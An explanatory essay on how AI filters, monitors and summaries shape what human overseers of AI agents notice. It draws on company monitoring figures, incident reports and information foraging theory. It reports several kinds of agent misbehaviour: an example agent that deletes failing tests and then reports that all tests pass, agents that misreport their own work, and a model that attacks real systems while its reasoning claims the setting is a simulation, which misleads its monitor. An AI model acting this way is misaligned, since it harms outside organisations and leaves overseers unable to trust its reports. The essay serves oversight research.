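# How AI filtering and summaries shape what human overseers of AI systems notice

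## Who oversees AI systems, and what stands between them and the record?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which humans monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, and disregard or reverse them. Oversight depends on someone noticing when something has gone wrong. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing such problems and acting on them.

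Overseers rarely work from the complete log of what an AI system did. Another AI system has usually selected, ordered, labelled or condensed parts of it first. This step is curation, and the AI system that does it is the curator. Whether an overseer notices a problem depends on both the curator and the overseer.

### Three overseers

Many overseers are users. A software developer, for example, may work with a coding agent, an AI system that takes a goal in plain language and then plans, edits files and runs programs on its own. The developer wants the result and also has to answer for it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they supervise such agents. The developers rarely watched an agent at work. They did most of their checking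 afterwards, and much of it relied on the plan drawn up beforehand, the test results, and the agent's closing account of what it had changed and why, rather than on the work itself. One participant skimmed that account to see that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". Another read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. The participants mostly handed over small tasks, which makes light supervision easier to defend.

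Some people do watch AI tools closely, at least when the tools are new. Cat Wu, of the team behind Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told the programmer Simon Willison that when the product came out in February 2025, Wu used to read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and frequently refuse.

An analyst who reviews flagged transcripts may have had no part in the events they document. Each transcript is the record of one run or one conversation, and it reaches the analyst through a queue filled by scanners. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a scanner as any automated method for detecting patterns in logs, from a keyword search to a language model applying written criteria. When a scanner finds a match, it flags the item for closer review. An analyst who works only from the queue sees nothing that the scanners did not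 flag.

The evaluator, finally, wants to know what a model can do and how it tends to behave, often before or soon after its release. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built for evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The tool turns a long agent run into a report with a timeline, on which language models have labelled each phase of the work. When it was tried on a run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write it up as a paper, the report showed much operational work and manuscript drafting, but little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. This is a substantial finding about how the agent does science, and an evaluator can reach it without reading the whole run.

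### The raw record

The raw record is the complete log of a system's work. According to Dubois and colleagues, it can include the instructions and messages the model received, its replies, its reasoning text, its calls to outside tools, the results of those calls, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. An agent's tool calls may include file operations, network requests and terminal commands.

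The research run that Pilditch and colleagues examined generated almost 13 million tokens. The main agent made about 554 tool calls and delegated parts of the job to 79 sub-agents, whose work accounted for 89% of the tokens. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so the run produced the equivalent of nearly ten million words. One person reading 250 words a minute, forty hours a week, would need about sixteen weeks to read it all, and longer where it contains code and error logs, which are slower to read than prose. Runs this large are not unusual. In an example that Dubois and colleagues use to teach log analysis, agents attempted 40 security puzzles ten times each and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or up to a billion tokens for the whole evaluation.

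Transcripts are hard to review for reasons besides their length. Pilditch and colleagues describe a "human attention bottleneck" in which a reviewer needs scarce expertise and has to connect events far apart in a transcript, while reviewing time cannot keep up with the volume of transcripts and the pace of new releases. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent produces many kinds of material at once, and faster than a user can meaningfully review it.

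Sometimes part of the record cannot be read at all. According to the developer documentation page *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought of Anthropic's Claude models, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Developers can request a summary, and on the recent models they get no readable reasoning unless they do. Each reply also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the developer's program stores and sends back but the developer cannot read. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason for summarising, and faster responses as the main benefit of omitting the summary. A member of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, gave another reason for hiding the reasoning in that product's interface, that "most people don't look at it".

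### Selecting, ranking, marking and summarising

Curation consists of four operations, and most tools combine several of them.

Selection determines which items reach a person. To find runs where an agent had refused its task, Dubois and colleagues built a simple scanner that searched agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few, but when the researchers read further, they found clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword. A reviewer who relied on the scanner would not have seen them.

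Ranking keeps every transcript but changes the order in which a reviewer sees them. If a tool sorts 300 transcripts by how suspicious they look and the reviewer gets through only the first 40 that day, transcript 200 goes unread, just as if it had been deleted.

Marking leaves the text in place and adds a label or highlight. On a Transect timeline, for example, a label might describe one stretch of the run as drafting the manuscript, and a reader looking for something else would skip it.

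A trace is the account of an agent's steps that an interface displays, usually in summarised form. In February 2026 The Register reported, under the headline *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, that Claude Code had stopped listing the files it opened and now displayed lines such as "Read 3 files". Developers objected that the file names had helped them catch mistakes early. Anthropic's lead for the product defended the change as a simplification that let users concentrate on what matters, and said a verbose mode was available for the rest. Both sides had a point, since people soon stop reading a trace that lists everything.

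Curation also changes the work left to the overseer. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An overseer who uses an AI curator spends less time searching and more time judging whether to believe what the curator returns.

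### Omission, distortion and the choice of curator

A curated account can fail by omission, when it leaves out something that matters, or by distortion, when it contains something false. For example, "Read 3 files" is true but omits the files' names. Dubois and colleagues warn about distortion, noting that language-model scanners sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript. Their remedy is to make the scanner cite the passage it relies on.

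Citations work well against distortion because the reader can open the cited passage and compare. Pilditch and colleagues link every label to its source because they fear that AI-assisted analysis could end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". The links are needed because, for example, their tool labels each sub-agent's role from the instructions it received, which may differ from what it then did. A reader who suspects a mismatch can follow the link to check.

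An omission gives the overseer no such starting point. An agent might run a test suite, see two tests fail, delete them and run the suite again. It could then accurately report that "all tests now pass," and every citation attached to that claim would support it. The overseer would look for the deletion only if they already suspected it.

It also matters who writes the account. Developers often rely on the system they are overseeing, since the coding agent does the work and then describes it. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions and reports that conceal failures. A developer can check whether an agent's changes match its stated reasons. A match offers some reassurance, but if the agent misunderstood the task, both would reflect the same mistake.

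An independent curator removes that weakness, though independence comes in degrees. Anthropic uses a different model to summarise Claude's reasoning, and Claude never receives the summary, but the same company runs both models. Dubois and colleagues report that language models acting as graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Transect can put the same question to several models and record where they disagree, but its developers caution that agreement does not make a label correct. Checking a label requires a trustworthy answer to compare it with, usually an expert's. An outside curator may also know less about the task than the agent does, so Dubois and colleagues advise supplying context that the transcript lacks, such as the intended solution to a puzzle when a scanner is checking for cheating.

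### A hundred problems in 100,000 transcripts

An invented example can show whether problems in a log reach the overseer. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, though AI companies have published some real figures on how much people read. A company holds 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain a real problem. A filter flags 1,000 transcripts for review, including 80 of the 100 that contain a problem.

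Recall is the share of all real problems that the filter finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems, here 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. The 20 problems the filter failed to flag are misses, and the 920 harmless transcripts it flagged are false alarms. Reviewers see false alarms all day but never see the misses, so a filter with poor recall can feel much the same to work with as a good one.

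Some filters score far better than this one. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 out of 1 for a language-model scanner that looked for refusals. However, recall is always measured against a chosen definition of the problem. While checking their results, the researchers noticed agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, and they rewrote their definition of an indirect refusal to cover such cases.

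In the example the reviewers do not read the 1,000 flagged transcripts. They read an AI-written summary of each. The summaries mention the problem in 60 of the 80 cases, and the reviewers recognise it in 45 of those 60. For any one of the original problems, the chance that a person notices it is

P(noticed) = P(flagged) × P(mentioned, if flagged) × P(recognised, if mentioned) = 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45.

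Each factor covers only the cases that remain after the previous stage, so the factors can be multiplied even if the stages are not independent.

| Stage | Problems still in view | Lost at this stage | Where the lost problems are |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | – | – |
| Filter flags 1,000 | 80 | 20 | Among 99,000 transcripts that nobody opens |
| Summary mentions the problem | 60 | 20 | In flagged transcripts whose summaries look harmless |
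| Reviewer recognises it | 45 | 15 | In summaries that a reviewer has read |

Of the 55 problems that go unnoticed, only 15 appeared in what the reviewers read. Perfect reviewers, who never tire and recognise every problem a summary mentions, would raise the total caught from 45 to 60, but no higher, because the other 40 problems do not appear in anything they read. Perfect summaries with the original reviewers would also give 60, and a perfect filter alone would give about 56. Reviewers can catch more than 60 only by opening transcripts whose summaries look harmless, and they choose which to open using cues in those same summaries. Search theorists call these cues information scent. Even if reviewers opened all 1,000 transcripts, they could catch at most 80 problems, because the filter removes the rest.

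A rate of 45% should be judged against what the same staff would achieve without curation. If a summary takes two minutes to read and a full transcript takes twenty, the time spent on 1,000 summaries, about 33 hours, would be enough to read 100 full transcripts. A random 100 of the 100,000 transcripts would contain 0.1 problems on average, and nine times out of ten they would contain none. If the staff kept the filter but read 100 of the flagged transcripts in full instead of the summaries, they could expect to come across eight problems. On these assumptions, the filter and the summaries each greatly increase the number of problems the staff find.

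The comparison counts only problems that someone has already defined. Dubois and colleagues had no scanner for refusals when they discovered that refusals were spoiling their security evaluation. Scores had come out unexpectedly low, so they opened some of the transcripts to find out why.

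## How much of what AI systems do is read by a person?

Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts every week, as many as the company in the invented example held in total, and people read about 50 of those. These figures come from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, and its September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes statistics that outsiders could follow, including how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic does not publish its total number of transcripts, so readers have to work out for themselves what share of them people read.

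### Fifty transcripts a week

The monitors work offline, reviewing transcripts after the agents have finished. They flag one or two in every thousand. Automated filters and AI-written summaries then narrow the flagged transcripts to the 50 or so that staff review.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, used the flag rate to estimate the total. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that has tested monitors for both Anthropic and OpenAI. If 100,000 flags amount to two in every thousand transcripts, the total is 50 million transcripts a week. If they amount to one in every thousand, it is 100 million. The share that people read is therefore between

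50 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00005% and 50 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0001%.

In other words, a person reads one transcript in every one to two million, and one flagged transcript in every 2,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figure covers only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Employees who use agents presumably look at some of the results for their own purposes, as the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews did. Pistillo and colleagues also present the figure as a share of agent "activity", but it is a share of transcripts, and a transcript can be a brief exchange or a run lasting more than a day.

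Reading a tiny share of transcripts could still be enough if the filters pick the right ones, but the number people read limits how many problems they can see directly. If one transcript in a million contained a serious problem, there would be 50 to 100 problems a week, and people who read 50 transcripts might see only half of them even if every filter worked perfectly. They could still learn of the rest indirectly, since one bad transcript often leads investigators to others like it.

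How well the filters work is largely unknown. Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a monitor should catch. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, notes that the company reports how often the monitors flag these transcripts but not how often they survive the later filters and reach a person. Anthropic has therefore published evidence about the first factor in the earlier formula, the chance that a problem is flagged, but little about the other two. Of every 2,000 flagged transcripts, 1,999 drop out during recursive summarization and human review, yet Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of those steps, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote.

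### About 1,000 alerts in five months

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, reviewed more than 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The monitor had access to everything the coding agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and the more severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of coding transcripts and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Pistillo and colleagues put the share escalated for review at between 0.001% and 0.01%, which corresponds to 1,000 alerts out of 100 million and 10 million transcripts, respectively.

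That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the absolute numbers are much closer. A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, against Anthropic's 50. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and an alert doesn't prove that someone read the whole transcript. Still, we would expect figures like these if the amount of human review depended more on the time set aside for it than on how much the agents do.

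OpenAI also reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently, along with others they had not. This is useful evidence that the monitor catches at least what people happen to notice at work, but it is weak evidence about how the monitor handles problems that are hard for both people and the monitor to see. The monitor's coverage is also uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, later estimated that it covered roughly 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

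A flag can reach a person quickly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. Anthropic's offline reviews are slower. They almost always take place within a week after the transcript is generated, or within a few days for a newly deployed model.

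### The case for letting AI do the reading

The companies' main argument is that AI systems produce too much for people to read. To resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. They generated 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person between 3,500 and 4,500 years to read full-time. Each additional check by a person also visibly slows the work. Anthropic has found that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

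One objection is that a company that does not fully trust a model should not use the same model, or a closely related one, to report on it. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitoring system replied that the misbehaviour seen so far was mostly an excessive drive to complete the task, or to appear to, rather than scheming against the company. On that view, the strongest available model makes the best monitor. The researcher added that several monitors check each transcript, some built on older models. This answer is reasonable for now, but it relies on what the monitors have found, and a monitor that shared a blind spot with the agent would miss any misbehaviour that fell within it.

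The volume of transcripts justifies using AI for the first reading, but it is a much weaker explanation for why people read 50 flagged transcripts a week rather than 500. At the twenty minutes per transcript assumed earlier, reading 50 takes about 17 hours, less than half of one person's working week. Long agent runs take far longer to read, but even at two hours each, 50 would occupy only two or three people.

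Pistillo and colleagues worry that human review could fall behind in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff reviewed 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, though they concede that reviewers could probably speed up. They also assume that people would need to see all 5,000, whereas filters handle twenty times that number in an ordinary week. But a company would have most reason to doubt its filters during an incident.

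### A search that missed an incident

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity test transcripts on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In a follow-up letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

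The first review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on AI agents to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered these in August while preparing material to share with METR, an outside investigator, and found among them a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

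Anthropic then scanned a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

People could not have read this many transcripts. At twenty minutes each, all 481 million would take about 80,000 working years, and the 9.2 million about 1,500. The first stage was well designed because it looked for something concrete, which a run would be likely to leave behind if it reached the internet. The scan found the four incidents again, but Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan, which makes this weaker evidence that the scan works. The result makes it unlikely that many similar incidents remain in those transcripts, but it doesn't show how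 many subtler ones a two-stage filter would miss.

### When the monitor believes the model

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents if they had been running at the time. New monitors that can block an action in progress reliably caught the behaviour. New offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, caught every incident except the most serious one.

In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen systems installed it. Throughout the run, the model stated in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor accepted this and concluded that the model was doing no real harm.

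The evidence against the model's claim was in the same transcript. Anthropic showed the output of each tool call from the run to separate instances of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. They were much more likely to interpret it as evidence of a real system than the model had been during the incident. In another test, researchers edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible and reran the model from points within the run. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, which suggests that its stated belief had not been driving its actions.

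These results complicate the advice from Dubois and colleagues to give a scanner more context, because the overseen model's own commentary is also context, and here it made the monitor worse. Reasoning often reveals problems that actions alone do not, so leaving it out is not a general fix. It would be safer to have one monitor read only the actions and results, and compare its verdict with that of a monitor that reads everything.

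People made a similar mistake. In its first report, on July 30, Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. After a fuller investigation, the company said it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Reading the transcript did not stop the human reviewers from relying too much on the model's account of itself, at least when they were working against a deadline.

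### Zero flags from a filter that was off

Unlike the monitors in these tests, a classifier meant to catch dangerous biological content was not working from May 2025 to April 2026 on the system Anthropic used to collect feedback from contractors. About 50,000 people used that system, and it held 133 million conversations, most of them open-ended.

The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the setting turned off both the blocking of harmful exchanges and the logging that would have sent them for review. If only the blocking had been off, flags would have accumulated and someone might have asked why. With both off, a reviewer would have seen no flags from the contractor system, just as if nothing harmful had happened there. The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic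 published its previous risk report, which did not cover the contractor system.

Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could run the missing check afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything people had typed during the affected period, and the scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Staff examined the remaining 62 by hand and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help.

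The outcome is reassuring, but people read 62 of 133 million conversations, and the conclusion about the rest depends on how well one AI scan worked. The episode also shows that a count of flags means little without a count of the transcripts the filter processed. A dashboard showing "0 flags from 0 transcripts checked" would have exposed the fault on the first day.

Anthropic announced in its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents after the cybersecurity incidents. Flag counts from before the extension therefore describe only part of what its agents did.

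### METR's review of the evidence

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

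If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, safety has not yet depended much on the monitoring. It will depend more on monitoring as the models improve, and the review gives some reason for concern. METR's reviewers read a version of the report containing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

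The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its monitoring without examining the transcripts or flags. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. METR has broader access for its investigation of the cybersecurity incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators.

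## How do people choose what to open and when to stop reading?

Reviewers with a thousand summaries and time to open only a few of the transcripts behind them have to choose which ones to open. According to information foraging theory, people make such choices by weighing what a source is likely to yield against the time it takes, much as an animal weighs a meal against the effort of getting it.

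Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, took this idea and most of their mathematics from optimal foraging theory, which biologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s to explain which prey an animal pursues and how long it stays in one feeding place. They replaced energy with the value of information, which depends on the reader's task. The same log entry can be worthless to a developer fixing a layout and vital to a security analyst. They also compared searching to a wolf's hunting and filtering to a spider's web. An overseer who works from a queue of flags depends on a filter that someone else usually built.

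### The average rate of gain

The theory starts from a ratio:

R = G / (T_B + T_W)

G is the total value a person gains, T_B is the time they spend between sources (finding and reaching them), and T_W is the time they spend within sources (reading them). R is therefore the average gain per minute.

Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, proposed the theory as a framework for military intelligence analysts, who also face more material than they can read and rarely learn how well they did. Bryant shows how to predict R from averages. Suppose a person comes across λ sources per minute of searching, and each yields g units of value and takes t minutes to read. In T_B minutes of searching, the person finds λT_B sources, gains λT_B × g from them and spends λT_B × t reading them. Putting these into the ratio and cancelling T_B gives

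R = λg / (1 + λt).

Biologists know this as Holling's disc equation. A person who spends a minute on one source gives up the R units they could have gained elsewhere.

### When to stop reading

Food tends to occur in patches, and a patch usually yields less the longer an animal feeds there. According to Charnov's marginal value theorem, the animal should leave before the patch is empty, when its current rate of gain has fallen to the average for the whole habitat.

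A transcript can be a patch too, and a tool that makes it easier to move between transcripts gives people a good reason to read less of each one. Suppose that what a reviewer learns from a transcript grows with the square root of the reading time, so that they learn twice as much in four minutes as in one. To learn the most per minute overall, the reviewer should then spend as long reading each transcript as it takes to reach the next one. If finding and loading a transcript takes ten minutes, they should read each one for ten minutes. If a better tool cuts the wait to one minute, they should read for only one minute. Their average gain rises from about 0.16 to 0.5 units per minute, but they now see only the opening of each run.

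Ranking has a similar effect. Pirolli and Card studied Scatter/Gather, a browser that sorted a large document collection into clusters and showed each cluster's typical words and most representative titles. Within a cluster, relevant and irrelevant titles appeared in random order, so a user scrolling down found relevant ones at a steady rate. They showed that if the browser put the likeliest titles first, the user would find relevant ones quickly at first and then more slowly, and should leave the cluster sooner. The same applies to a queue of transcripts sorted with the most suspicious first. A reviewer who stops early may be following Charnov's rule exactly, even if a serious case lies further down.

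Nobody can follow the rule exactly, because it requires knowing R. Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, lists a "completely informed" forager among the standard patch model's assumptions, and Eliassen (2009) asks how an animal could know the average for its habitat without learning it or inheriting an expectation of it. People seem to get by with rougher rules. Bryant describes experiments by Payne, Duggan and Neth in which participants responded to their rate of gain but also tended to switch tasks once it fell below some threshold. Another rough rule is to leave after a certain time without finding anything, which works well where finds are frequent but badly on a long agent run with a single incident in its ninth hour.

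### What to open at all

Charnov's rule applies once a person has opened a source. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, also developed diet models, which concern the kinds of item a person pursues in the first place. If the diet includes several kinds of item, each with its own rate of encounter, gain and reading time, the average rate of gain becomes

R = Σλg / (1 + Σλt),

where each sum runs over the kinds in the diet. To find the best diet, rank the kinds by profitability, which is gain divided by reading time (g/t). Start with the most profitable and add the next as long as its profitability exceeds the R of the diet so far. Stop at the first kind that falls short, because time spent on it would earn more elsewhere.

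Bryant retells Pirolli's example of a woman who runs a business by email. Each order earns her $10. One junk message in a hundred saves her $10, so a junk message is worth 10 cents on average. Any message takes a minute to read. If she gets two orders in an eight-hour day, reading only orders earns her about 4 cents a minute ($10 every 241 minutes). Reading junk is worth 10 cents a minute, so she should read it too. If orders arrive every hour, she earns about 16 cents a minute from orders alone and should delete the junk unread.

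Whether a kind of item is worth reading depends on how useful it is for the time it takes to read, and on how plentiful the better items are. The amount of junk doesn't affect whether the junk is worth reading. If better items become more plentiful, junk can stop being worth reading even though it is as useful as before.

### A threshold for opening transcripts

The same reasoning gives a threshold for an overseer. Let one unit be the value of a typical summary. Reading a summary takes two minutes, and a minute passes between one summary and the next, so

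R = 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3 unit per minute.

A full transcript takes 30 minutes to read. In that time the overseer could read ten summaries and gain ten units of value, so a transcript is worth opening only if they expect to gain more than ten units from it.

Suppose that an agent disabled a security check halfway through a run, and that finding this out would be worth 40 units. If the summary mentions the disabled check, the overseer expects to gain about 40 units from opening the transcript, and opens it. If the summary describes only a routine update, the overseer might expect to gain only 6. Opening the transcript would mean giving up 10 units, so the overseer leaves it closed.

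How high the threshold stands depends on what else is waiting:

| Situation | R (units per minute) | A 30-minute transcript must promise more than | Open one that promises 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day: ten minutes between summaries | 1/12 | 2.5 units | Yes |
| Ordinary day: one minute between summaries | 1/3 | 10 units | No |
| Backlog: the next summary is always ready | 1/2 | 15 units | No |
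| Backlog, and each summary yields 2 units | 1 | 30 units | No |

On a quiet day the overseer would have opened the transcript and found the disabled check. A backlog raises the threshold for opening a transcript because there is always something else to read. In this model, once another summary is always ready, 10,000 waiting summaries raise the threshold no higher than 100 do. In practice, a manager who wants the queue cleared by Friday will probably raise the threshold further.

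A curator that signals some problems well can also make an overseer less likely to find the others. Suppose that, on the ordinary day, one summary in twenty correctly points to a transcript worth 40 units. Reading twenty summaries and that one transcript takes 90 minutes and yields 60 units, so R rises to 2/3 and the threshold rises from 10 to 20. The overseer now finds more problems than before, but a transcript expected to yield 15 units is no longer worth opening, as it would have been without those clear signals.

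### How cues become a promise

The overseer's figure of 6 is an estimate of what opening a source would yield, based on cues such as its title or a summary. Pirolli and Card call this kind of estimate information scent.

Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, built a computer model of web users that calculates scent from word associations. The model represents a person's goal as a set of words and compares them with the words in a link. Someone looking for medical treatments for cancer might see a link containing "patient", "dose" and "beam". None of these words appears in the goal, but they often occur near words that do, so they suggest that the link leads somewhere useful. In the model, each word in the link activates the goal words associated with it, a process called spreading activation. The activation of goal word i is

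A_i = B_i + Σ W_j S_ji,

where the sum runs over the words j in the link. B_i is the word's starting activation, which Fu and Pirolli set to zero because the goal stayed the same throughout each task. W_j is the attention that link word j receives. S_ji is the strength of the association between the two words, which the researchers estimated from how often the words occur together in large collections of text. The scent of the link is the sum of A_i over all the goal words.

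People don't always pick the link with the strongest scent, so the model turns scent into a probability:

P(link n) = e^(scent of n / τ) / Σ e^(scent of j / τ),

where the sum runs over all the available links and τ sets how much chance enters into the choice. Three links with scents of 3, 2 and 1 would attract about 67%, 24% and 9% of clicks if τ is 1. If all three had a scent of 1, each would get a third. The chance of opening a source therefore depends on its competitors as well as on its own description.

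For a reviewer looking for tampering, the summary "deleted two failing tests" has a strong scent, meaning it suggests that the full record is worth opening. "All tests now pass" has almost none, though it can describe the same run. File names also provide scent, which helps explain why developers objected when Claude Code replaced them with a count.

### Clicking, reading on and giving up

The first version of the SNIF-ACT model assumed that people assess every link on a page before choosing. Fu and Pirolli tested it on detailed recordings of four people doing two tasks each. Of the 91 links these people clicked, the model ranked 19 first on their page and 15 second. The researchers also expected people to leave a website when its scent declined. Average scent did drop just before people left, but there were so few departures that the drop could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.56).

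In the second version, the model reads links in order and may stop at one that seems good enough. After each link it updates the value, U, of three possible actions:

- Read the next link: U becomes (U + scent of the current link) / (1 + N).
- Click the best link so far: U becomes (U + scent of the best link) / (1 + k + N).
- Go back: U becomes the average scent of earlier pages, minus the average scent of the links read on this one, minus a fixed cost of going back.

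N is the number of links read so far, and k is a constant that makes the model slow to click at first. The third line is close to Charnov's rule, but uses earlier pages in place of the habitat. In Fu and Pirolli's example, scent falls from 10 to 2 over the first five links and then stays there. After four links, clicking the best one becomes more likely than reading on, and after eight, going back becomes the most likely action.

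The researchers compared this version with 590 sessions in which 74 people looked for information on Yahoo's help pages or a company's internal website. They also tested the first version and a rival model that stopped and clicked based only on the number of links read. R² here is the share of the variation in people's clicks that each model accounts for.

| Model | Yahoo help pages | Company website |
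|---|---|---|
| SNIF-ACT 2.0: scent, links read in order | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| SNIF-ACT 1.0: scent, all links compared | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Position model | 0.45 | 0.03 |

For decisions to go back, SNIF-ACT 2.0 reached 0.80 and 0.73. These are good fits, but the test favoured the model because Fu and Pirolli left out the least-visited 30% of pages and put the model back on the person's path whenever it chose differently. When the model ran freely on easy tasks, it found the target less often than people did.

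On four of the hard tasks, nobody found the target page, and neither did SNIF-ACT 2.0. The first version of the model often found it because it compared every link, including those at the bottom of the page that people and the newer model seldom reached. Stopping at a good enough link saves time on most pages, but it means people miss what is further down.

### The curator writes the scent

Much of the early work on information scent already involved cues written by a machine. In *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997), users chose among clusters of documents based on summaries that the browser had generated. An overseer is in a similar position, except that the system under review may also have selected and summarized the material.

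On the open web, thousands of people write the links, and a user who finds one site's titles misleading can go elsewhere. An overseer, by contrast, may get every summary from one curator. They would discover that a summary was misleading by opening the transcript, but a summary that makes the transcript sound dull keeps them from opening it. The overseer in the worked example opens only transcripts that look better, so they would go on believing that the dull-sounding ones are worth about 6 units.

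Leaving a transcript closed can therefore be a reasonable response to bad cues. After an incident, it is fair to criticize a reviewer who ignored a summary that indicated 40 units. But if the summary indicated only 6, a more diligent reviewer with the same queue and summary would have made the same choice. The remedy in that case is to improve the summary or require reviewers to open some transcripts regardless of their summaries.

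### Fewer people open the source when a summary is present

Web search provides the largest body of evidence on what people do when a machine-written summary appears before the sources. Google's AI Overviews usually appear above the links on the results page. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, covering 68,879 different searches, of which 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

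Longer searches and questions are more likely to produce a summary, though, and these may need fewer clicks anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that both differences remained after they accounted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. They still make no causal claim, since other differences between the searches could matter.

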